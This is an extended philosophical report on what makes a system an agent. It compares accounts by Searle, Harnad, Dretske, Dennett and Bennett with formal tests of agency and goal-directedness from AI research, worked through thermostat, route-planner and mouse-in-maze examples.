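Many people object that the man is only a part of the system. No single nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese, so the man's ignorance doesn't show that the whole room lacks understanding. Searle answers that the man could memorize the rule book and work outdoors, and then he would be the whole system and still not understand Chinese. The two-threshold rule would be easy to memorize. But in the robot version the man would also have to become the sensor and the heater, and it is much less clear how he could do that by memorizing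 anything.

Understanding Chinese also takes much more than believing that a room is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that someone could think a sophisticated robot had dog-level beliefs and desires without thinking it understood any language.

According to Searle's *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), brains are machines that think, and any machine with the same causal powers would think too. Searle doesn't say which powers these are, so we can't use this test to decide whether a machine more complicated than a thermostat or a route planner thinks.

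### Symbols with a meaning of their own

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted half of Searle's argument. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he compares a program that only manipulates symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads to more symbols that the learner can't read. The program's symbols likewise mean nothing to it, though they may mean something to the people who use it.

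Harnad proposes to fix this by building from the senses upward. A system would first learn to sort what its sensors receive into categories, such as horses and striped things. The names of these categories would be its basic symbols, which it could combine into others. If it could recognize horses and stripes, we could tell it that a zebra is a striped horse, and it could recognize a zebra the first time it saw one. Harnad doesn't think we can finish the program first and attach a camera afterwards, because finding the right way to connect the symbols to the world is most of the problem.

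Searle's man couldn't do everything that such a robot does. He can match symbols by following a book, but sorting light or sound into categories isn't symbol matching. So the Chinese room doesn't show that a robot built in this way would understand nothing. The robot might still understand nothing, though, and Harnad's proposal is better read as a condition on having meaningful symbols than as a guarantee of a mind.

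The route planner clearly fails this condition. Its letter C stands for a place only because a driver reads it that way. The old thermostat is an odder case because its metal strip bends with the warmth of the room, so its internal state really does depend on the room's temperature. But it has no symbols to ground and can't sort anything into categories beyond too hot and too cold.

### Dretske on learning

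The philosopher Fred Dretske asked how the meaning of an internal state could affect what a system does. A soprano's high note can break a glass no matter what her words mean. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske argues that a belief, by contrast, causes behavior at least partly *because* of what it indicates, or indicated while the system was learning.

The bend in the thermostat's metal strip indicates the temperature and closes the contact that starts the heater. It closes the contact, rather than doing something else, because an engineer who knew that the bend indicated the temperature arranged it that way. So what the strip indicates helps to explain what the thermostat does, but only through the engineer's knowledge and purposes. The same holds for the route planner. The number 1 on the road from C to B affects its display because a programmer knew what that number would stand for.

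By contrast, a young bird that catches a wasp and gets stung will afterwards turn away from black and yellow stripes. Its response changed because, in its own experience, stripes indicated a sting, not because anyone arranged it. If the bird later refuses a harmless striped fly, we can say that it mistakes the fly for a wasp without asking what any designer intended.

Dretske applies the requirement strictly enough to exclude fixed, inherited reflexes, even those that natural selection favored because of what they respond to. Selection explains why animals with such a reflex exist, but in his view nothing that happened to an individual animal explains why its reflex works as it does.

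His requirement lets in some machines that we might expect it to exclude. A thermostat might have to warm a room from 17 to 20 degrees by 7:00, and also sense the temperature outdoors. The heater needs half an hour on mild mornings and an hour on freezing ones. After recording this for a few weeks, the thermostat starts the heater at 6:00 instead of 6:30 whenever the outdoor reading is low. Low readings now have this effect because, in the device's own past, they indicated that the room would warm slowly.

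One could reply that a designer still decided that 20 degrees by 7:00 would count as success, whereas nobody had to tell the bird that stings are bad. This seems right, but it means that learning isn't enough to make a system an agent. Things must also be good or bad from the system's own point of view.

Dennett gives Dretske the same answer he gave Bennett, that there are only differences of degree. He compares a system that tracks meanings perfectly to a frictionless bearing. If he is right, the learning thermostat and the bird are at different points on a single scale.

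### A system with something at stake

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) try to explain what a system needs to have norms of its own. They set three conditions for agency, which a bacterium swimming toward sugar can illustrate.

The first condition is individuality. A system's own activity must establish where it ends and its surroundings begin. A bacterium does this by continually rebuilding the membrane that separates it from the water. Neither machine maintains itself in this way. We have to decide whether the thermostat is only the box on the wall or also includes the wires and the heater. The route planner's boundary is even less clear, because its code may be on a phone and its map on a computer in another country.

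They call their second condition interactional asymmetry. An agent and its environment constantly affect each other, but the agent must at least sometimes be the one that adjusts the relation between them. A leaf does nothing to change how the wind carries it, but the bacterium changes how much sugar it meets by changing how it swims. This condition differs from the 1943 test of active behavior, which was whether the object supplies the energy. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted a soaring bird as passive because the air carries it, but a bird that tilts its wings to stay in a rising current is surely adjusting its relation to the air.

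The thermostat arguably meets this condition to a small degree, since it changes how fast the room gains heat, but it does so only when the room's temperature crosses a threshold. The phone planner doesn't meet it at all, because it does nothing until someone asks for a route, and a person has to act on what it displays.

The third condition is normativity, which requires the system to adjust its activity according to its own norms. The bacterium can succeed or fail by its own standard because it will starve if it keeps swimming the wrong way. When the thermostat or the planner fails, the harm falls on the people using it and not on the machine. The people in the house suffer if the thermostat lets the room fall to 5 degrees, and the driver gets stuck if the planner directs her into a flood.

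We can try to give the thermostat something at stake. Suppose it hangs in an empty cabin where, if the heating failed, the pipes would freeze and burst and the water would ruin the thermostat. By keeping the cabin warm, it helps to preserve itself. It still doesn't seem much more like an agent, perhaps because it doesn't meet the first condition. It lasts because its plastic and metal last, not because it continually makes and repairs them as a living thing does.

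These conditions draw the clearest line between both machines and living things, but they face two objections. A driving planner that could take a passenger across a continent would still fail the first and third conditions, however well it dealt with floods and closed roads. People also often act against their own survival, as in a hunger strike. A defender could say that a person's habits and commitments also maintain themselves and have norms of their own, but would then need to explain why a machine's stored goals could never do the same.

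### Natural selection as a designer

Dennett rejects the distinction between derived purposes and original ones. In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), he imagines someone who plans to live until the twenty-fifth century by hibernating in a capsule. To protect the capsule, she builds a robot that can find energy, avoid danger and deal with situations she can't foresee. For four hundred years it makes its own decisions while she sleeps. If derived purposes don't count, nothing the robot does is for a purpose of its own. But Dennett, following the biologist Richard Dawkins, thinks natural selection built us as machines for preserving our genes, so our purposes are derived too.

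He also argues that what counts as an error depends on some larger purpose. His example is a vending machine that accepts American quarters and, just as readily, a Panamanian coin of the same size. In the United States, accepting the Panamanian coin is a mistake. If the owners move the machine to Panama, accepting a quarter becomes the mistake, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Similarly, he holds that we can't say what an animal or a person believes without assumptions about what natural selection designed them to do.

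Bennett thinks the comparison fails. What counts as an error by the vending machine changes because its owners' wishes change after it has left the factory, whereas an animal's evolutionary history can't change during its life. The machine is also so simple that it doesn't matter whether we can find errors in its behavior. If we can't, we may say that it makes none and still find errors in an animal that deals with flies and bark in many different ways.

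Bennett's main doubt is whether evolution belongs in the concept of belief at all. People explained one another's behavior by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone thought of natural selection. They could do so because these explanations depend on how a creature relates to its actual and possible surroundings, not on how such creatures came to exist. Evolution can still support predictions about new behavior, but Bennett thinks learning could support them without evolution. He says an animal that could learn but had not evolved would be biologically absurd, but the idea contains no contradiction.

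Bennett seems to be right about the concept, since a child who has never heard of Darwin can know that the cat wants to come in. But on either Bennett's view or Dennett's, being made by somebody doesn't disqualify the thermostat. People also have derived purposes if Dennett is right, and they are still agents, while if Bennett is right, a thing's origin doesn't settle whether it has purposes. A reason to exclude the thermostat has to concern what it is like now, such as having nothing at stake or, as in Bennett's unity condition, behaving in too few ways.

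### A minimum that ignores where goals come from

A recent attempt to define agency excludes the thermostat in just this way. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, is a theoretical paper, with no experiments, about AI assistants that stay with a person all day and must decide when to interrupt. It requires an agent to have five elements, each at least in part:

- Perception tells it what the situation is.
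- Intent is what it remains committed to over time.
- Affective-conative inference weighs what matters here and now, given those commitments.
- Constraint limits what it may do.
- Feedback revises all of these in light of what happens next.

A system that lacks any one of them is not an agent, however capable it is. Ferreira counts a system as an autonomous agent even if its goals first came from outside, as long as nobody now holds an authorization over it that they could revoke.

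On this view, the thermostat is not an agent because it never weighs whether to act. In Ferreira's model, each of an agent's commitments has a degree of readiness, and the agent considers acting on a commitment only when its readiness rises above a threshold. The threshold goes up when interrupting someone would be disruptive or acting would be risky, and it comes down in an emergency. Even when readiness passes the threshold, the agent may decide to wait. The thermostat's threshold is fixed at 19.5 degrees, and the heater comes on whenever the temperature drops below it. Ferreira describes the thermostat's behavior as merely triggered, rather than commanded or proactive.

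A different thermostat might let the room stay at 18 degrees at night because the boiler wakes the baby, but not if the baby has a fever. We would be more inclined to call this thermostat an agent, even though the parents gave it all its goals.

The phone planner would also fail, because it has no feedback from the road and compares travel times without judging whether a delay matters to the driver. A planner that tracked the car would have feedback, but it would still lack that judgment if it announced every missed turn in the same way. Waiting for a request doesn't by itself disqualify the phone planner, since Ferreira allows that a system that acts only when told can meet the minimum.

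Ferreira also says that we never observe agency directly and can only infer it from patterns in what a system does over time. But weighing what matters happens inside a system, so behavior may not reveal it. A thermostat with a long enough list of fixed rules about babies, fevers and boilers might behave for weeks exactly like one that weighed what mattered.

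## Can behaviour alone show that a system is an agent?

Dennett asks only how well the intentional stance predicts a thermostat's behaviour, so it isn't a problem for him if that behaviour can't show whether the thermostat weighs what matters. But we would still need to know how accurate the stance's predictions must be, and what to compare them with. Several AI researchers have proposed ways to calculate this.

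### Two descriptions of one machine

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe a system in two ways and compare the results. We describe it as a device by stating a rule that links its inputs to its outputs. For a thermostat, the rule is to start heating if the temperature is below the setting. We describe it as an agent by stating a goal, such as keeping the temperature close to the setting, and predicting that it will do whatever serves that goal best. They present these as versions of Dennett's physical and intentional stances and leave out the design stance, although we would normally work out the thermostat's rule from its design.

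As Orseau and colleagues report, Dennett wrote in 2009 that the thermostat is the simplest artifact that can sustain the intentional stance. They put it on "the knife edge" because describing it as an agent is about as simple as describing it as a mechanism. A falling stone is easier to describe with Newton's laws, because if we say that it wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a parabola and not some other path. The intentional description is simpler for AlphaGo's policy network, since "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than the list of numbers that determines its moves. Comparing descriptions in this way is close to Bennett's unity condition.

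The comparison has four steps:

1. Record the system's inputs and outputs.
2. List the rules that a device might follow and give each a weight. Work out how probable the recorded outputs would be under each rule, and take the weighted average. Call this Md.
3. Do the same for a list of goals that an agent might have, and call the result Mg. The agent may make mistakes, so it chooses a best action most of the time and something else at some error rate. Nobody knows this rate in advance, so average over all possible rates.
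4. Assume that the system was equally likely to be an agent or a device before anyone watched it. Bayes' rule, which tells us how to revise probabilities in light of evidence, then gives P(agent) = Mg / (Md + Mg).

### Moves on a grid

Orseau and colleagues compared two descriptions of a triangle that moves one square at a time through a maze with four coloured balloons. The first treats the triangle as a device whose next move depends only on its last move and on what is in the square in front of it. There are 24 such situations and four possible moves in each, which gives about 280 trillion rules that assign one move to each situation. The second treats the triangle as an agent that wants to reach one of the balloons and usually takes a shortest path there.

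The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the probability that each description assigned to the triangle's moves. A lower number means a better prediction, and a difference of 2.3 means the probabilities differ by a factor of ten.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Reached a balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 |
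| Headed for one balloon, then changed to another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 that it was an agent. When it took 66 steps to reach a balloon that needed only 36, the odds rose to about 98,000 to 1. Orseau and colleagues explain that this balloon was hard to reach, which made up for the detours. They also tried a triangle that followed the walls. The odds favoured describing it as a device, because the rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the same moves as a desire to avoid walls.

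The result for the triangle that changed balloons depends on letting the agent switch goals occasionally, which Orseau and colleagues do because people often switch goals. If the agent has to keep one goal throughout, its number for the same moves rises from 30.30 to 92.14, and the odds become about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device.

Neither description fits the random triangle. Giving each move a probability of one in four would score 138.63, which is better than both. The formula still gives a 92 percent probability that the triangle is a device, because its only options are agent and device.

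### The thermostat and its web page

Orseau and colleagues do not calculate anything for a thermostat, but we can apply their formulas to one. Suppose it has a single threshold and we check it 25 times. The room is cold 12 times and warm 13, and the heater is always on when the room is cold and off when it is warm.

The device model has to learn what the thermostat does in the cold and in the warm separately. At the first cold check, it gives "on" a probability of 1/2. After one "on", it gives 2/3, then 3/4, and so on up to 12/13. Multiplying these 12 fractions gives 1/13. The 13 warm checks give 1/14 in the same way, so Md is 1/13 × 1/14 = 1/182.

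For the agent model, suppose there are three equally likely goals: holding the room at its setting, keeping the heater on and keeping it off. If the agent has the first goal, it did the right thing all 25 times. Because we don't know its error rate, the probability of this is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × 25/26 = 1/26. If it has either of the other goals, it made about 12 mistakes, so those goals add almost nothing to Mg, which is therefore about 1/3 × 1/26 = 1/78.

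The odds are thus only 2.3 to 1 that the thermostat is an agent, and small changes to the models can reverse them. With seven equally likely goals instead of three, Mg falls to about 1/182 and the odds are even. Alternatively, we could keep three goals and give the device model a single error rate, as the agent model has, and four equally likely rules, one for each way of pairing "on" or "off" with cold and warm. The correct rule and its exact opposite then contribute 1/26 each, because the opposite rule also fits the record if its error rate is close to 100 percent. Md becomes 1/4 × 2/26 = 1/52, and the odds are 1.5 to 1 that the thermostat is a device.

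Now suppose that the thermostat only displays its answer, like the thermostat web page, while the possible goals still concern the room and the heater. Neither answer serves any of these goals better than the other, so an agent would choose between "on" and "off" at random. No choice could be a mistake, so we can set the error rate to zero. The probability of getting the 25 recorded answers from an agent is then (1/2)^25, or about one in 34 million. Md is still 1/182, so the odds are now about 184,000 to 1 that the page is a device.

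But we could also have included goals about what the page displays. If "display the right heater setting" is one of three such goals, Mg returns to 1/78 and the odds return to 2.3 to 1. The same 25 answers can therefore be strong evidence against agency or weak evidence for it, depending on which goals we include.

### The route planner in the same formula

The route planner does much better than the thermostat if its goals can be about what it displays. Suppose the planner answers one request on each of the 15 maps that have an open route from A to D, and displays the fastest route every time. For each request, it could have displayed any of three routes or a message that there was no route. If a device model treats each map as a separate situation, no situation occurs twice, so the model can only give each answer a probability of 1/4. Over 15 requests, Md is about one in a billion.

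For the agent model, suppose the possible goals are to display the fastest open route, to display the slowest open route, or to always display the message. The first goal fits all 15 answers, so Mg is about 1/3 × 1/16 = 1/48. The odds are roughly 22 million to 1 that the planner is an agent. This quantifies the earlier finding that the intentional stance saves more work with the planner than with the thermostat.

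The device model did badly here because its list of rules left out the planner's own program. "Add up the minutes on each open route and display the lowest total" is also a rule linking inputs to outputs, and it predicts all 15 answers. If the list included this rule with a reasonable weight, most of the planner's advantage would disappear.

Orseau and colleagues run into the same problem in the most general version of their method, which includes every rule that a computer could follow. They weight a rule by 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length of its description in bits, so shorter rules count for more. But one of these rules is a program that works out what an agent with any given goal would do, so describing an agent as a device adds at most the fixed length of that program to the description. They suggest also penalising programs for running time, which would count against devices that plan.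 Agents would not be penalised for their planning, so everything might look like an agent, and to compensate they suggest reducing a goal's weight from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. The adjustment is sensible, but it shows that whoever applies the test already has some idea of which things should pass.

### A goal for every behavior

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) doubt that we can identify agents by their behaviour at all. They imagine a theorist who knows a system's entire policy, the rule (possibly probabilistic) that gives its output for each history of inputs. She knows far more than someone who has watched the system for 25 steps, because she also knows what it would have done with any other inputs.

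She then looks for an environment and a goal for which this policy would be the best possible. The goal is always to make some event happen at least once. If she finds such a pair, she may treat the system as if it believed it was in that environment and wanted that event. The environment doesn't have to resemble the system's real one, because an agent can be wrong about where it is.

Every policy is best for some combination, though sometimes in a trivial way. For instance, if success is certain whatever a system does, all policies do equally well. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) also prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* that a policy is the *only* best one for some combination exactly when it is deterministic, meaning that the same history of inputs always produces the same output.

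It is easy to find a combination of beliefs and goals that fits the behaviour of a deterministic system. We can suppose that the system has some goal and believes it will lose all hope of achieving it if it ever does anything other than what it actually does. This works for the thermostat, the route planner and even Dennett's lectern.

Behaviour alone can't show that a random system is an agent. Suppose a device switches the heater on or off by tossing a fair coin. If its chance of success is *a* with the heater on and *b* with it off, its overall chance is (*a* + *b*)/2. This is never higher than the larger of *a* and *b*, so the device would do at least as well by always choosing the better option. Tossing the coin can be best only if *a* and *b* are equal, and then always choosing "on" is equally good.

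An exception is that a random policy can be the only best one for a system with limited abilities. McGregor and colleagues illustrate this with a version of a well-known puzzle about an absent-minded driver. In a simple form of the puzzle, the driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether he has already passed the first. If he always turns off, he leaves too early, and if he never does, he misses both exits. If he turns off with probability 1/2 at each exit, he takes the second exit a quarter of the time, and no other policy without memory does as well.

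McGregor and colleagues call their result a kind of "no-go theorem" and direct it at the method of Orseau and colleagues. Every system behaves as though it had some goal, so we can't recognize agents by checking whether a system behaves that way.

This does not fully refute the method, because Orseau and colleagues agree that we can describe every physical system in either way and ask only which description is better. But the theorem does show that we can't tell which is better from behaviour alone. If we add "keep running in circles" to the four balloons as a possible goal, the agent description of the circling triangle becomes as good as the other one. We can keep the original result only if we leave such goals off the list or give them very little weight.

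McGregor and colleagues also admit that their theory gives no way to tell which goals and beliefs are more natural to attribute than others, and they doubt it would often be useful to say that a system believes it must act exactly as it does. They suspect the solution involves limits on what a system can remember and compute.

Even if we know a system's goal, its behavior may not reveal its beliefs. In another example, a system needs only one success and can't tell whether its first step succeeded. If it did, the system is now in environment X, where action A would bring a second success. If it didn't, the system is in environment Y, where it needs action B. Even if it is in X nine times out of ten, it should always choose B, because its choice only matters in Y. Someone who watches it choose B every time can't tell whether it is sure that it is in Y, or thinks it is probably in X but has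 nothing left to gain there.

### Reading beliefs from the inside

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, use a system's internal states as well as its behavior. (A POMDP is a mathematical decision problem in which the agent cannot directly see the state of the world.) They test whether we can consistently read each internal state as a set of probabilities about hidden facts. When an input arrives, the new internal state has to represent the probabilities that Bayes' rule would give, and the output has to be the best one given those probabilities and some goal.

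One example is a machine that stores a number between 0 and 1. It gives output 1 if the number is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise, much as a thermostat compares a reading with a threshold. We can read the number as the machine's estimate of the probability that the world is in the first of two hidden states.

When the machine's number is 0, this interpretation treats the machine as certain that the world is in the second state. The machine then gives output 1, and the interpretation assumes that the two states are equally likely at the next step. The machine receives input 1 with probability 1/5 in the first state and 3/5 in the second. If that input arrives, Bayes' rule gives the first state a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25. The machine's own formula for updating its number also gives 0.25, and it matches Bayes' rule for other numbers and inputs as well. The machine's outputs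 are also the best ones for a particular set of rewards.

Few machines have internal arithmetic that fits this well. A simple thermostat that stores its latest reading as "cold" or "warm" also passes, but only trivially. We can read the stored word as certainty that the room is cold or warm, and suppose that the thermostat gets a reward for heating only when the room is cold. Each new reading replaces the previous certainty, as Bayes' rule requires if the sensor is never wrong.

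The thermostat web page would also pass Biehl and Virgo's test if it stored what the visitor typed. Whether an interpretation is consistent depends only on the machine, not its surroundings, so we may read the page as believing that it heats a room. Biehl and Virgo point out that we can even interpret a machine with no outputs as influencing the world, though such actions "remain confined to the interpretation." We can use their test to check whether a set of beliefs is consistent, but not whether it has any connection to the room. The test also requires perfect Bayesian reasoning, which would exclude most people. They say they chose these conditions for precision rather than realism.

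### How much better than chance

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues use a system's behaviour to calculate a score for one goal at a time. The better we can predict the system's choices by assuming that it pursues that goal, the higher the score.

The simplest example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose it goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time. To predict it, we consider a range of imaginary mice, from one that moves at random to one that always gets the cheese. The best predictor is the one that also gets the cheese 80 percent of the time. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the real mouse's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss. The real mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

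The single-threshold thermostat also scores 0.69 per choice if the goal is a room close to 20 degrees. The thermostat web page scores zero for the same goal, because MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't score above zero for a goal it can't affect. This agrees with the calculation for a thermostat that only displays its answer. But the score doesn't depend on whether the system helps or harms the goal. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, and so would a thermostat wired backward. MacDermott and colleagues suggest giving such systems a negative score if this seems wrong.

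The goal a designer chose may not be the one that scores highest. MacDermott and colleagues tested this in a small grid world where a program has to reach a goal area and avoid a cliff. They widened the goal area from one square to four and calculated the best policy each time. The score for the designer's goal fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, then rose slightly to 18.9 with four. When more policies can reach a goal, reaching it is weaker evidence that the program was aiming for it. But when an algorithm searched for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The program always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the designer's described its behavior better.

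According to MacDermott and colleagues, an earlier method by Kenton and colleagues finds an agent in one diagram of the mouse but not in another, although both represent essentially the same causes and effects. The new score removes this difference, but it still depends heavily on which goals we consider. If goals can be about a system's own outputs, every deterministic system gets the highest possible score, much as in the no-go theorem. The web page, for instance, would score 0.69 for displaying the right words. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces would not be very informative.

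We can avoid this trivial result by counting only goals about things other than the system's own outputs. This restriction seems the best reason to set aside the page's supposed desire to display the right heater setting. It also gives some support to the connection view, because a system then has to affect something beyond its own outputs to score at all.

### Wanting cheese

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their examples are weaker evidence against such measures than they seem. In one, a maze contains no cheese, so a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that searches. They conclude that any system would count as directed toward anything beyond its influence. However, the mouse's goal-directedness score is zero here, as it is in their example of a black hole that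 swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest score any behavior could get. This is true, but it only means that no behavior in that maze could be evidence of wanting cheese.

Their objection about how finely we describe a goal is more serious. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. All of these goals predict the same run through the maze, and we could only separate them by changing the maze. Similarly, "a room at 20 degrees" and "a reading of 20" get the same score for a thermostat until somebody puts a candle under the sensor. We can test any two descriptions we think of, but there will always be finer ones we haven't tested.

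Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that these methods usually treat everything outside the system as passive. If two mice race for the same piece of cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. When one turns away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. As the number of possible decisions grows, calculating the best moves soon becomes impractical. Route planners for cars would have a similar problem in heavy traffic, because the fastest road for one car depends on which roads the other planners choose.

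A low score may also reflect a lack of ability more than a lack of interest in the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) deals with this by comparing how well a system does with how well it could have done by using its abilities fully. A score of 1 means it used them fully, and 0 means it did no better than chance. In one task, the system has to build a tower from blocks. A system that measures blocks badly won't build the best tower, but it can still score 1 if it uses its abilities fully. Similarly, a thermostat with a weak heater would score 1 on a freezing night if it kept the heater on, even if the room never got above 15 degrees. But the score depends on what someone decides the system is able to do. If we said the thermostat could have done better by starting before the cold arrived, its score would fall.

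### What depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgment about agency depends on choices of this kind, which together they call a reference frame. One choice is where to draw the system's boundary, which all the calculations above take as given. Another is which goals count as meaningful. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees has the goal of setting it to 20. They also cite an older result that any behavior is consistent with a goal on which every outcome is equally good.

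We also have to choose what counts as adapting. If any change in output counts, an ordinary thermostat adapts, since it heats when the room is cold and stops when it is warm. But we could say that it never adapts, because it always follows the same rule. Abel and colleagues support their conclusion with a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof for later work. They call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong, since there is a good reason to exclude goals about a system's own outputs.

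The term "reference frame" comes from physics, where a passenger walking through a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground. Speed is still not a matter of opinion, because there is a right answer once we choose a frame. Similarly, the observer chooses the list of rules, the list of goals and the weights, but two observers who choose the same ones must get the same odds from the same record. They should also agree about some facts that don't depend on their lists, such as what the thermostat would do if the room were colder, and whether anything the web page displays changes the temperature.

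We can also ask how far our assumptions would have to change to reverse a result. With the original lists, we would end up unsure about the circling triangle only if, before watching it, we thought it nearly 300 million times more likely to be an agent than a device. To end up unsure about the route planner, we would have to start out thinking it 22 million times more likely to be a device than an agent. For the thermostat, adding four possible goals is enough to change the result. We can shrink the first two numbers by adding a goal or a rule made to fit the behaviour, but then we have to justify adding it. With the thermostat, two reasonable people could easily choose different lists and reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

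## Does rewiring the same program change whether it is an agent?

The thermostat web page can change the temperature only if a reader acts on what it displays. Suppose one visitor always does. Every ten minutes she reads a thermometer, enters the temperature, the setting of 20 degrees and whether the heater is on, and then switches the heater on or off to match the display.

If the room warms by a tenth of a degree a minute and cools half as fast, as before, she and the page control the temperature fairly well. At 19.4 degrees the page displays "heater on." Ten minutes later the room is at 20.4, which is between the thresholds, so the heater stays on. After twenty minutes it is at 21.4 and the page displays "heater off." The heater stays off for the next three readings, 20.9, 20.4 and 19.9. After an hour the room is back at 19.4 and the cycle starts again. An ordinary thermostat would have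 kept the room between 19.5 and 20.5. The pair overshoots by almost a degree because she checks only every ten minutes, but they will also respond if someone opens a window.

The page's code is the same. The only change is that a user now follows its instructions, and the views discussed so far differ on whether that affects the page's status as an agent.

### The page, the user and the pair

On the predictive view, the page and the user together are the best candidate for a desire for 20 degrees, because we can predict the room's temperature by ascribing that desire to the pair. If we ascribe a desire to the page alone, we can predict only some words. If we ascribe to the user a desire to obey the page, we can predict what the heater will do, but only if we know what the page will display. The intentional stance also lets us predict much about her that has nothing to do with the page, such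 as that she will stop if she smells smoke. Dennett could count all three as intentional systems to different degrees without choosing one as the real agent.

The connection view has more trouble, because the page now seems to meet all three conditions, with a person in place of the wires: its input comes from the present state of a room, its computation concerns that room, and its output changes what the user types next. Franklin and Graesser would still exclude the page, since someone else feeds it input and uses its output, but they couldn't exclude the page and user together for that reason. A defender could also say that the user might stop obeying, but wires can fail too. It seems better to attribute the apparent desire for 20 degrees to the whole loop. The thermostat on the wall is also only part of a loop, since it can't warm anything without a heater.

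If internal search makes something an agent, the page doesn't become one when a person always obeys it, because it still only compares a number with two thresholds. Obedience does matter for the phone planner, which searches among routes it can't drive itself. The planner and a driver who always follows its display together form a system that searches among its own possible actions, as the most plausible version of the search view requires.

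Someone who thinks neither machine has purposes of its own will say that the pair holds the room at 20 degrees because the user wants to be warm. But suppose she is there only because a landlord in another city, who wants to keep the pipes from freezing, pays her to follow the page, and she has never asked why. Her purpose is then to earn money, and the warm room serves the purpose of the landlord, who is outside the pair.

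Acting toward a goal takes at least four things: the goal, some knowledge of the situation, a way of working out what to do, and the means to do it. One person usually has all four, but people often divide them up. An executor uses her own judgment to carry out a dead man's wishes, and a patient may treat himself at home by following a doctor's plan. The machines in this report also divide them up.

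| | Thermostat | Web page and user | Phone planner and driver | Driving planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The setting someone chose | The setting the user types | The driver's destination | The passenger's destination |
| Knowledge | The sensor | The user's thermometer | The stored map and the driver's eyes | The stored map and the car's sensors |
| Working out what to do | Two thresholds | Two thresholds | Search | Search |
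| Means | The heater | The user's hand and the heater | The driver and the car | The car |

All four columns are complete, which suggests that rewiring mostly changes which parts belong to one machine. But a system can have every part and still do badly if the parts can't share information. When the driver reaches the flooded road at C, she knows about the water, and the planner can find another route. But the planner has no way to receive her information, so it sends her back into the flood.

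### Rewiring as a test of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) includes rewiring in its definition of an agent. In the short version, an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently.

Kenton and colleagues compare a firm with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, but a firm that sets its price to maximize profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. An observer who saw only what each of them actually does might not be able to tell them apart, which is one objection they raise to the method of Orseau and colleagues. Kenton and colleagues also point out that describing a system by a goal can't shorten the description much when the system has only a few possible behaviors. This probably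 helps explain why the odds for the thermostat came out so close to even.

The main example is a mouse that starts on the middle one of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose 75 percent of the time and on the other side 25 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse ends up on its chosen side only 25 percent of the time, choosing right gives a chance of 0.30 and choosing left gives 0.70. A mouse that has had enough trials to learn about the ice will then start choosing left.

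Two further checks show what the mouse is after. If its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position was only a means of getting the cheese. If its choices no longer affected its position, it would stop adjusting even to where the cheese was, which shows that it was adjusting for the sake of a result.

Suppose an electrician connects a thermostat's heater backward, so that it runs when the thermostat's contact is open and stops when the contact is closed. At 19.4 degrees the thermostat closes the contact, and the heater stays off. An hour later the room is at 16.4 degrees and the contact is still closed. Closing the contact now has the opposite effect on the room, but the thermostat follows the same rule as before, so it doesn't meet the definition of an agent. Kenton and colleagues discuss nearly the same case, a heater that someone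 has altered so that it cools, and conclude that an existing thermostat is not an agent.

The designer passes the test, because she would have made the contact open in the cold if she had known about the backward heater. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent, and remark that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from that process. This is surely true, but the bottle cap would pass in the same way, since its designer would have made a wider cap for a wider bottle. Including the designer therefore doesn't explain why people say that a thermostat wants something but never say this of a bottle cap.

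The obedient user also passes, provided she is willing to stop following instructions that don't work. After an hour of following "heater on" while the room gets colder, she will suspect the switch and start doing the opposite of what the page displays. Her ability to adapt is what allows the user and page to adapt as a pair.

The route planner is harder to classify. When someone closes the road from C to B and marks this on the map, displaying A–C–B–D would no longer get the driver to D, and the planner displays A–B–D instead. We can say that the planner adapted by changing its policy only if we treat the map as part of the planner. If we treat the map as an input, like the driver's request, the planner has kept the same policy of displaying the fastest open route on whatever map it has.

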